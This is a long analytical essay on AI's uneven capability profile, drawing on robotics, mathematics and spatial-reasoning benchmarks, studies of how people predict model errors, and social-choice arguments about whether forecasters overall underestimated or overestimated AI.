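The explanation based on closed rules is older than the others, and part of it has already proved wrong. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes an influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who thought a computer's abilities depended on a programmer writing rules for every contingency. Neural networks then learned to do many things that nobody could write rules for. Erdil says clear criteria for success still matter, partly because they make it easier to train a model with rewards.

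Chess fits all of these explanations. A program can play itself millions of times, the rules determine who won, and losing does no harm. Distinguishing between the explanations requires cases where their predictions differ.

### Computer vision after 2012

Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing it after about 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples) made machines much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but they lacked fast graphics chips, which only came into use for AI around the time of the breakthrough.

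The evolutionary explanation can't account for that date, since vision had evolved long before both 1988 and 2012. It also fits poorly with later progress. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in the 2010s, at conversation in the early 2020s, and at settling famous mathematical problems in 2026, which is roughly the order in which evolution produced sight, language and mathematics.

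In Moravec's defence, that comparison is between recognising a cat, which any child can do, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had ever done. Vision also turned out to be several abilities, and the ActiveVision puzzles showed that machines still lacked some of them long after 2012.

Those puzzles are hard for the rival explanations to account for too. Because a program generates them, developers could produce unlimited training data and check every response automatically. But this only helps if developers use the puzzles in training, and a model learns nothing from rewards if it never gets an answer right. One could test the explanations by training a model on millions of such puzzles. If it then learned to follow any tangled line as well as a child does, a lack of data would look like the main obstacle. If it improved only on puzzles very similar to those it had trained on,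 Erdil's claim that brains have better algorithms for seeing would look stronger.

### Robots and the laundry

Moravec expected general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, as soon as a robot's computer could perform a billion operations per second. He thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Computers passed that speed long ago. Erdil estimates that a single H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, has about as much raw processing power as a human brain, even though his figure for the brain is at least ten times Moravec's. Robots that can cook and clean in any home still haven't arrived, so a lack of computing power can't be the whole reason.

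Robots have, however, learned to fold clothes. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's robot, Memo, folded and stacked the garment in 99.1% of 785 attempts in homes that were new to it, taking a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that in a trial in 20 more homes that autumn, Memo handled 1,860 garments over 121 rounds of folding and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. At the speed reported in July, that would be about 72 hours of folding, with people in control for around nine minutes.

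The 99.8% is a share of working time, so it doesn't measure how many garments Memo folded properly. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would get through a basket of 15 without a failure about 87% of the time, if failures are independent.

Commercial laundries are getting similar machines. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French start-up Gobano folded white towels for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace.

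Sunday left socks, bras and underwear out of its test because people normally pair, sort or hang them. Folding is also only one part of doing the laundry. In October, the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could reliably carry the basket to the machine, sort the clothes by programme, take them out, hang them up, fold them and iron them.

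Success rates on other chores are much lower. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a real robot arranging several items for bedtime succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts with a standard control model and 14 of 20 with the best alternative. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), overall success on simulated kitchen tasks ranged from 17.6% to 42.8% across systems. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the winner of a 2025 contest in simulated housework fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, reports in *winning behavior 1k challenge* that its system had almost solved some chores but failed others in all ten trials.

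Robots often get most of the way through a chore and fail at the end. In *X2Real* (2026), the model DreamZero finished fewer than 5% of its tasks but earned 34 points out of 100 for partial progress, and final steps that needed precision were a common problem. General-purpose models have similar trouble when they control a body. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 object-handling tasks. When it had to sit down, it found the target in six episodes, and in five it got within 20 centimetres and tried to sit, but it never succeeded.

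Sunday's experiments give the clearest evidence about why folding came first. The team gave the same final training in folding to versions of its model that had been trained on different amounts of general data, collected from people wearing sensors. The version with no general data succeeded 96% of the time in familiar settings but only 14% in unfamiliar ones. With about an eighth of the data, success in unfamiliar settings rose to 90%, and with all of it, to 100%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. Because only the amount of general data changed, the experiments test the data explanation much better than comparing, say, chess with cooking.

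Robots have far less data for learning most chores than language models have for learning language. Language models learn from a large part of the internet. For the 2026 edition of its contest, BEHAVIOR supplied 1,950 hours of human demonstrations covering 100 household tasks, which is about a year of full-time work for one person. Learning from mistakes is also slow, because a robot has to make them in real time, and it sometimes breaks dishes in the process.

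The data explanation completes Erdil's rather than replacing it. A child learns to fold a T-shirt from far fewer examples than Memo needed, as we would expect if evolution had given people better algorithms for handling objects. But Sunday's results are evidence against the idea that perception and movement are so hard that machines must learn them last.

Fung's favourite contrast also shows that "movement" is too broad a category. At a robot competition in Beijing this year, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Running is at least as old as handling cloth, but a track is flat and predictable, while a shirt changes shape whenever someone touches it. Here the distinction between closed and open settings is a better predictor than evolutionary age of which skill machines learn first.

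### Mathematics, and reasoning without an answer key

Closed rules explain progress in mathematics less well. The rules of proof were as strict in 1965 as they are now, and a failed attempt wasted only time, yet more than sixty years passed between the first theorem-proving programs and the results of 2026. During those years, models learned to draw on an enormous body of human mathematical writing, and developers learned to train them with automatic checks. Closed rules made those checks possible, but they weren't enough without this training.

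The results fit Erdil's prediction that AI would learn abstract mathematics early. But they are weak evidence for his reasoning, because anyone who expected AI to learn tasks with checkable answers first would have predicted the same thing.

They are harder to reconcile with what Narayanan wrote in January. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that could work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan observes that such programs broke down outside narrow domains, and suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the perception and common sense underneath it. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts coffee mugs is evidence against the strong form of that idea. But the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary language, and may have picked up much of the common sense that way.

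Narayanan also wrote that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, and he gave scientific research as an example of an open-ended field where AI couldn't replace human expertise. In less than a year, the idea proved false for at least some kinds of reasoning. He had acknowledged that he could be wrong and that there could be a breakthrough tomorrow.

Narayanan's essay already contained the best reply. He argued that AI gets good at chess because it can play millions of games and find out immediately who won. It can't get such quick, accurate feedback on legal arguments. A computer can also check a proof written in Lean, so AI could be superhuman in mathematics and remain mediocre at law or management.

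I think this reply is sound as far as it goes, but the two kinds of reasoning are less distinct than it suggests.

A computer can check a finished proof but not a mathematician's hunch about which approach to try. The Riemann proof depended on several such hunches, including one of Claude's, so rewarding a model for correct final answers can evidently teach it some judgement about the intermediate steps. Law and business also have final results, such as rulings and profits, but these arrive slowly, depend partly on luck, and are far fewer than games of chess.

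Much therefore depends on whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. In their conversation, Cotra asked what would happen if training on games and code made AI good at messier work, and Narayanan agreed that significant progress of this kind would count against his view. Senior management is a useful case to watch because the predictions about it differ. Erdil expects AI to take over substantial parts of it fairly early because managers differ so much in ability, although he also expects a severe shortage of data. If checkable answers matter most, AI should take over this work late.

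It may be hard to tell who is right, because the lack of a quick test for business strategies makes AI harder to evaluate on them, as well as harder to train. Someone would have to track the results of many comparable decisions by people and by AI for years.

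## Why an uneven profile produces surprises in both directions

Forecasters must have expected a different profile for an uneven one to lead to overestimates in some domains and underestimates in others, as the third premise says it does. The table gives three invented cases in which someone predicted a model's z-scores for mathematics and vision. J is the model's jaggedness index.

| | Forecast (maths, vision) | Actual (maths, vision) | Errors | J |
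|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, and forecast correctly | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Even, and early everywhere | −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1.5, +1.5 | 0 |
| Even, but forecast to be uneven | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0 |

The uneven model surprises nobody. The model that came early has an even profile, yet it is an upward surprise in both domains. The last model's profile is just as even, but it produces one surprise in each direction because the forecaster thought machines would be better at seeing than at mathematics. An uneven profile is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for surprises in both directions. Those surprises depend on how the model's profile differs from the one someone expected.

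Morris and colleagues write that a smooth frontier would be fairly easy to extrapolate, while a jagged one can surprise people who track only the general level of ability. They are right about the shape of the profile, since anyone who knew how good a smooth model was at mathematics would also know how good it was at vision. But that person could still be wrong by ten years about when both abilities would reach human level.

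### Common errors and domain errors

A forecaster can misjudge the overall pace of progress, or which abilities will come first, or both. To separate the two mistakes, write the error in domain i as

$$e_i = m + d_i$$

Here m is the common error, the average error over all domains, and dᵢ is the domain error, the difference between domain i's error and that average. Suppose a forecaster's errors on five benchmarks are +30, +22, +12, +2 and −6 points. The common error is +12, and the domain errors are +18, +10, 0, −10 and −18. Only the last benchmark is a downward surprise, because its domain error of −18 outweighs the common error of +12.

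How often this happens depends on the ratio of m to s, the standard deviation of the domain errors. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve and m is positive, the share of downward surprises is the area under a standard bell curve below −m/s. The last column of the table assumes that the domain errors are independent.

| m/s | Share of downward surprises | Chance of at least one in ten domains |
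|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |

In the example with five benchmarks, s is about 13 and m/s is 0.92, so the formula gives 18% downward surprises, close to the actual one in five.

Surprises in both directions are therefore a matter of degree. When m/s is 2, only about one error in 44 is negative, and "people underestimated AI" is a fair description of the record. But someone who looks through ten domains has a one-in-five chance of finding a downward surprise. The Riemann hypothesis and coffee mug examples show that errors of both signs are possible, but they don't show whether m/s is closer to 0 or to 2.

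Calculating m and s also requires measuring the errors on a common scale. Averaging a 14-year error on a theorem with a 15-point error on a picture test gives a meaningless number, although one can count plus and minus signs whatever the units.

Whether AI exceeds or falls short of expectations depends on the forecaster as much as on the AI. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its worst results see slow progress, since every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, while people who judge it by its best results see fast progress. If each group expects AI's other capabilities to improve at the pace it has noticed, the same models will mostly exceed the first group's expectations and fall short of the second's. Coey thinks the worst results are the more misleading guide, because by the time a very jagged model's weakest skill reaches human level, its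 other skills will be far beyond it.

### Do people expect machines to find the same things hard?

The second premise is that people misjudge the shape of the profile because they assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested that assumption with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured the difficulty of each question as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard.

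Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Another 222 made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. For each additional percentage point of adults who got a question wrong, the estimates fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT actually got about 80% right at every level of difficulty, so people overestimated it by about 10 points on the easiest questions and underestimated it by about 15 points on the hardest.

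Their average estimate was 80%, a common error of only about two points, and their errors on easy and hard questions had opposite signs. The third premise predicts this pattern, although here it appears between levels of difficulty within mathematics rather than between domains.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the habit with a simple formula. If a task's difficulty is δ_H for people and δ_A for the machine, a forecaster perceives the machine's difficulty as λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the forecaster projects human difficulty onto the machine. Subtracting the true difficulty gives the size of the mistake:

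$$\tilde{\delta}_A-\delta_A=\lambda\,(\delta_H-\delta_A)$$

This is zero if forecasters don't project at all or if tasks are equally hard for people and machines, so the argument needs both of its first two premises. A positive value leads to an upward surprise and a negative value to a downward one.

The effect is real but modest. Difficulty explained about 12% of the variation in estimates about ChatGPT, compared with 39% for estimates about people, and 43% of the estimates about ChatGPT were exactly 100%. The design may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants had to solve each question before making an estimate and so had just felt how hard it was. Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as somebody who is good at maths. Their estimates about it fell with difficulty at almost the same rate, and from a similar starting point, as the estimates of the most optimistic tenth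 of those judging a random person.

### From one answer to the next

The same habit affects what people conclude from a model's successes and failures. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils get an easy question right 99% of the time and weak ones 90%. On a hard question, the figures are 60% and 10%. If the pupil gets the hard question right, the chance that the pupil is strong rises from 50% to 86%, whereas getting the easy one right raises it only to 52%. Failing the easy question lowers it to 9%, and failing the hard one to 31%.

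When a model's abilities are uneven, its success on hard questions is weak evidence that it can answer easy ones, so people misjudge it if they reason as they sensibly would about a pupil. One impressive answer leads them to expect too much of the model on related tasks, and they are then surprised when it does badly. One silly mistake leads them to expect too little.

Participants in the mathematics experiment reasoned in this way about ChatGPT. When they learned that it had solved a hard question, they raised their estimate for a different question by roughly 13 points more than when it had solved an easy one. Failing an easy question cost it about 5 points more than failing a hard one. (Both figures come from applying the study's measured slopes to the gap in difficulty between its easy and hard questions.)

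The habit persisted despite feedback in another experiment, where participants chose 60 times whether to give a question to a person or an AI and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. At the end, 34% of participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those to whom the experimenters had presented it as a "black box". These groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the difference suggests that a humanlike manner encourages people to reason about a machine as they would about a person.

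A field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows the effect of silly mistakes. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and gives mostly very useful answers. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable failure, while advice on baby food is a bizarre one. Parents who saw the more bizarre failures lowered their opinion of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the understandable ones, though other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally unhelpful. They were also less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot afterwards (39%, compared with 49%).

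Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Seeing a right answer about a television sitcom didn't affect their predictions about arithmetic, but seeing a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism.

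Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on these responses to predict when people would revise an estimate. It predicted an average 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. They then used it to check whether eight models succeeded where people would expect them to. GPT-4 ranked first when users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on a model but last when they needed to be 99% confident, although the scores at 99% were very close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model). The more capable model gave people more reasons to be confident, including where it failed. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which player was in which position in a football puzzle and then got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

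Those models are now outdated, but the findings about people are more likely to last. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran a related experiment with a scripted assistant instead of a real model. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning trips and 90% on questions about pictures, and the 240 participants did the tasks in random order. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the first task thinking the assistant was right 80% of the time would therefore start the second with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who finished at 40%.

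Beliefs carried over between grammar and picture questions here, even though the two seem as unrelated as sitcoms and arithmetic. One possible reason is that participants saw ten answers per task from what they took to be one assistant, which gives more of an overall impression than a single answer does. Part of the link could also come from people who are optimistic about everything. But general optimism can't explain why the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted what people expected on the next, because the order was random. Accuracy no longer predicted those expectations once the analysis took people's stated beliefs into account.

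Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake, which seems too strict. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, some carry-over is sensible. Participants had less excuse for revising their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Someone who starts with a wrong idea of an AI's profile will keep it longer than necessary. Knowing more about AI didn't help much, since the carry-over was almost the same after adjusting for AI literacy.

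### How well human difficulty predicts models' mistakes

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether the difficulty of a task for humans is a good guide to its difficulty for machines. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference timetable, each with 15 wordings. They measured human difficulty as the failure rate that people expected of an average person.

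Accuracy had a strong negative correlation with human difficulty, except for BLOOM models on addition. But the models also failed on very simple items. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly on medium and hard items. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

A forecaster can correctly rank items by difficulty and still overestimate a model on some and underestimate it on others. People expect a model to be nearly perfect on easy items and to get much worse as the items get harder. If its accuracy starts lower and falls more slowly, they will overestimate it on the easy items and underestimate it on the hard ones.

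Recent models show the slower fall, although their scores on easy items are much better. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement. People got 87.2% of questions right when comparing positions, such as which object is closer, but 71.3% when judging whether objects lay within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, a fall of 9 points compared with 16 for people. Predicting Astra's second score from its first by assuming a human-sized drop would have given 78%, which is 7 points too low. The comparison is only approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

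In word puzzles, too, what is hard for people tends to be hard for models, but there are large exceptions. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they were generally more accurate on items that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite mismatch when models had to find words that fitted certain letters. More than 83% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each word 98.3% of the time, and the doubled consonants seem to have been the cause. The models also agreed more with each other about which puzzles were hard than any of them did with people.

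Some evidence suggests that human difficulty becomes a better guide as models grow. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation before the end corrects it. In every family of models, the larger ones came closer to the human ranking of difficulty. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found a similar trend across seven kinds of sentence for models with publicly available weights. If that were true of other abilities, the second premise would be much weaker, because the order people project would be roughly correct. But understanding sentences is a narrow skill that models learn from human writing. Zhou and colleagues also found that models with additional training to follow instructions tracked human difficulty less closely than models without it.

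Marking schoolwork gives another reason for caution. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pooled results on AI marking of short answers, found that agreement among human markers didn't reliably predict how well models did. But markers can disagree because a question is vague, so their disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

Nearly all of this evidence compares harder and easier items of the same type, where human difficulty predicts AI difficulty fairly well. The argument is about domains, where it probably predicts less well, as Wang, Insulla and Montanari found when they compared mazes with arithmetic puzzles. None of the experiments on expectations tested whether people rank whole domains by human difficulty when they predict AI progress. People who rank problems this way within mathematics probably also do so between mathematics and vision, but this is an inference.

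### Forecasters who follow trends

The experiments on expectations are also limited because Vafa and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux, and Biswas and colleagues studied members of the public, most of them recruited online, rather than people who forecast AI for a living. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), on the use of language models to simulate participants in psychology experiments, warns that researchers can also expect a model's performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. But a researcher who makes this mistake about a psychology experiment may not make it when forecasting benchmark results.

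A forecaster with several years of benchmark scores can extend the trend without considering how hard the questions are for people. Other forecasters reason explicitly about how machines differ from people. In December 2024, for example, Erdil predicted that AI would automate abstract mathematics before plumbing, the opposite of what the human order of difficulty would suggest. The second premise is therefore much better supported for the public than for specialists.

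Specialists can still overestimate or underestimate AI. Moravec knew well that perception was hard for machines, yet he forecast general-purpose robots by about 2010. He was too optimistic because he extrapolated the growth of computing power, not because he confused what is hard for humans with what is hard for machines.

The game-like test ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a trend can depend on which scores are used to draw it. A straight line through the best scores from March and 9 July 2026 predicts about 11% for 2 September, while a line through the scores from 9 and 24 July predicts about 90% for the same day. GPT-6 scored 99.95%, so the first forecast was almost 90 points too low and the second about 10 points too low, and neither error came from assumptions about what humans find difficult.

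People who forecast this way can be surprised in both directions only if trends change pace differently in different domains. Better training methods might instead speed up every trend at once. The forecast errors would then mostly be shared across domains, and nearly all of them would be underestimates.

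## Whether a single overall verdict makes sense

People underestimated AI overall if it turned out more capable overall than they had forecast. When AI beats the forecast in some domains and falls short in others, some conclude that the overall question is ill-posed. "Ill-posed" can mean several things, and the argument for counting surprises domain by domain depends on only one of them.

### Four meanings of "ill-posed"

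There may be a correct overall verdict that nobody knows, because most people never write their forecasts down and AI has yet to reach many of the milestones that others have predicted. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls such a gap "tentative" because more information or thought could close it. He calls a gap "assertive" if it remains even when the reasoning is complete.

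The question may also be underspecified, because someone who asks whether people underestimated AI may not say whose forecasts they mean, or whether a model has to succeed once or every time. On ARC-AGI-3, a forecast of 80% would have been too low under one test setup and too high under another. The remedy is to ask the questioner, who often knows which meaning they intended.

Even when the question is fully specified, the answer can depend on arbitrary weights given to different capabilities. Two people could agree about every forecast and every error and still reach opposite verdicts because one cares more about mathematics and the other about housework. Asking the questioner which weights to use may not help, since many people who ask have none in mind.

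The most radical possibility is that overall capability doesn't exist. The question of whether AI is more capable overall than forecast would then have no correct answer.

The argument against a single overall verdict depends on the claim that the weights given to different domains are arbitrary. If the problem were missing data or a vague question, people could collect more data or ask a better question. The claim that overall capability doesn't exist would also be enough for the conclusion, but it is implausible, because if AI had beaten every forecast in every domain by ten years, people would plainly have underestimated it.

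### An example with five tasks

Suppose someone forecast how many years AI would take to match skilled people at five tasks, and AI has now matched them at all five. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Coding | 13 | 8 | +5 |
| Writing essays | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Playing a video game | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Doing laundry | 7 | 14 | −7 |

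The average error is +3 years and the median is +1, so the forecaster underestimated AI. Without theorem proving, the average is −1.25 and the median is −1.5, so the forecaster overestimated it. Both lists are defensible, because theorem proving is among the most impressive things AI can do, but very few people do it for a living.

Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the other four tasks share the remaining weight equally, the average is positive as long as theorem proving gets more than about 6%. With equal weights it gets 20%, so the average is positive. But someone who weighted the tasks by how many people do them might choose 1% for theorem proving, 9% for coding, 20% for essays, 30% for the game and 40% for laundry. The average would then be −3.15 years.

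Even people who agree on equal weights have to decide how to measure an error. Theorem proving took a third of the time the forecaster expected, but the video game took five times as long as expected. One could average the ratios of forecast to actual waits, using the geometric mean so that "twice as long" and "half as long" cancel out. By that measure, with the same dates and weights as before, the forecast waits were about 11% too short, so the forecaster overestimated AI.

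### When "more capable overall" is true

Philosophers have studied many concepts with this structure. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, call a concept multidimensional if whether it applies to something, and to what degree, depends on several underlying factors. For example, how democratic a country is depends on its elections, turnout, civil liberties and courts. People still want to compare how democratic countries are overall, and often do.

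In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain how such comparisons can be true without an agreed formula. They call a way of combining the dimensions admissible if the context doesn't clearly rule it out. One athlete is determinately more athletic than another if every admissible way of combining speed, agility and endurance puts that athlete ahead. If exactly one way is admissible, the comparison is sharp. If several are, it is vague, with borderline cases. If none is, the word is incoherent when used of things overall. They think most multidimensional adjectives are vague.

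The same test works for forecasts. Let eᵢ be the error in domain i and wᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall error is

$$E(w)=\sum_i w_i e_i$$

People determinately underestimated AI if E is positive for every reasonable set of weights, and determinately overestimated it if E is negative for every reasonable set. If E is positive for some reasonable sets and negative for others, neither verdict is determinate.

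People can therefore agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the weights. In the five-task example, suppose they agree only that each task should count for at least 15%. The average error is lowest when laundry gets 40% and the others get 15% each, and it is still +0.5 years, so everyone should accept that the forecaster underestimated AI. If some of them think a task could reasonably count for as little as 10%, laundry could get 60%, and the average could be as low as −2 years.

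The argument for counting by domain has a gap. Even if people have overestimated AI in some domains and underestimated it in others, and no single set of weights for the domains is the correct one, the overall question may still have an answer. It has no answer only if some reasonable weights give overestimation overall and others give underestimation.

Sen (1970) developed this idea for comparisons of people's welfare in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, which studied the cases between full comparability and none. Economists had mostly assumed one or the other. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. Even without knowing exactly how to compare one person's pleasure with another's pain, we can conclude that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost.

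Economists' measures of inequality can disagree in a similar way. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, compares two groups of six people with the same average income. The first group is slightly more unequal by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure (0.282 against 0.280), but slightly less unequal by economist Anthony Atkinson's measure (0.127 against 0.132). The poorest person has more money in the first group, $4,000 compared with $3,400, but the poorest two together have more in the second. The standard measures agree when the same group comes out ahead however many of the poorest people are counted.

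Sen thinks people make too much of the lack of a common unit in such problems. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both in the same unit. A common unit also doesn't always settle the verdict, since the errors in the five tasks are all in years and the verdict still depends on the weights.

Equal weights need a justification, even as a default. In an election they are a matter of fairness to the voters, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that nobody owes fairness to a dimension, and that some dimensions may matter more. Their effect also depends on how someone draws up the list of dimensions, because splitting a domain in two doubles its influence.

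Philosophers disagree about what to say when reasonable weights conflict. Sen thinks we can conclude, after reflection, that neither option is at least as good as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one of them must be, although it is indeterminate which. In the five-task example, if AI masters laundry seven years late, as in the table, many people would say that the forecaster underestimated AI overall. If it were a century late, most would say that the forecaster overestimated it. With equal weights, the verdict switches at 22 years, but it is hard to see why that would be right and 15 or 30 wrong. Which view is correct makes little difference to the argument about forecasts, since on both views neither verdict is determinately true for some intermediate delays.

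### Do impossibility theorems rule out an overall verdict?

Some results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's votes or preferences, seem to support the radical view that overall capability doesn't exist. The best known is a theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He proved that if all one has is each voter's ranking of the options, no method of combining the rankings always satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. One of them is that adding another option shouldn't change the order of the existing ones.

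Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat measures of AI performance as the voters and find the same problem in a real benchmark. On its formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore beat the next on two of the three measures, in a circle. When Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures, they found circles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

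Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, but it breaks the condition about adding options. On world history questions, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, reversed the order of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects. These problems aren't inevitable. For example, a majority gives a coherent order if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. All 57 subjects met this requirement in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

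Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options to rank. Asking whether people underestimated AI involves only two, the AI that arrived and the AI they forecast, so a majority vote across domains can't produce a cyclic ranking. In the five-task example, AI beat the forecast on three tasks. A majority vote is coherent but crude, because it gives the one-year error on essays as much weight as the 20-year error on theorems. Arrow's theorem would matter more for ranking ten forecasters, but even then it assumes that only the order of the options in each domain is known, whereas forecast errors also have sizes.

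Those sizes may be on different kinds of scale, such as years for milestones and points for benchmarks, and judges who compare essays may provide only a ranking. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures, again for three or more options. If dimensions on different kinds of scale aren't comparable, any method that satisfies several plausible conditions must base its verdict on one group of dimensions and ignore the rest, for instance by counting benchmarks and disregarding milestones.

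Hedden and Nebel reject the theorem's assumption about measurement as too restrictive. Roughly, the assumption is that rescaling one group of dimensions must never change the verdict. But someone who switches from years to months can keep the same verdict by dividing the weight on that domain by twelve. The theorem does make clear that anyone who combines years with points has to decide how many points count as much as one year. That choice is another weight to justify, but it is no reason to think that overall capability is a myth.

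### Dominance

An overall verdict is easiest to defend in cases of dominance, where the forecast errors in every domain have the same sign. If AI became capable of all five tasks earlier than forecast, the average error would be positive under every set of weights. Philosophers call the principle behind this Strong Pareto: if one thing is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, it is better overall.

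Hedden and Muñoz (2024) defend the principle against recent counterexamples. One objection to such principles is that more isn't always better, since a soup can have too much salt. Hedden and Nebel reply that the relevant dimension is closeness to the ideal amount of salt. Similarly, an AI that writes longer essays than forecast isn't an upward surprise unless the essays are also better.

Dominance is very demanding, because a single domain that goes the other way rules it out. Suppose AI arrived ten years early in 49 domains and a month late in one. Dominance fails, but the late domain would need more than 99% of the weight for AI to be late on average. Such cases needn't be rare, since even a large error shared across domains can leave one or two where AI falls short of expectations. Dominance is therefore sufficient for a determinate verdict but not necessary. A later section covers how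 close the actual record comes to dominance, given that recent errors seem to run mostly one way.

### Purposes that supply the weights

A specific purpose can also make an overall verdict possible, because some abilities matter more for it than others. Sometimes the purpose also determines how the abilities combine.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) defines full automation as the case where it would be optimal to give every task in an organisation to AI. For each task, it compares the cost of using the best AI with the cost of using the best person, including the expected cost of unreliable work, broken rules and damage to the organisation's reputation. If a person is cheaper at even one task, full automation is not optimal. It therefore depends on the task where AI is weakest compared with people, however good AI is at the others.

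In many jobs, one bad step also spoils the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call these O-ring jobs, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model them by multiplying the quality of the tasks together. They conclude that bottlenecks matter more than the average share of a job that AI can do.

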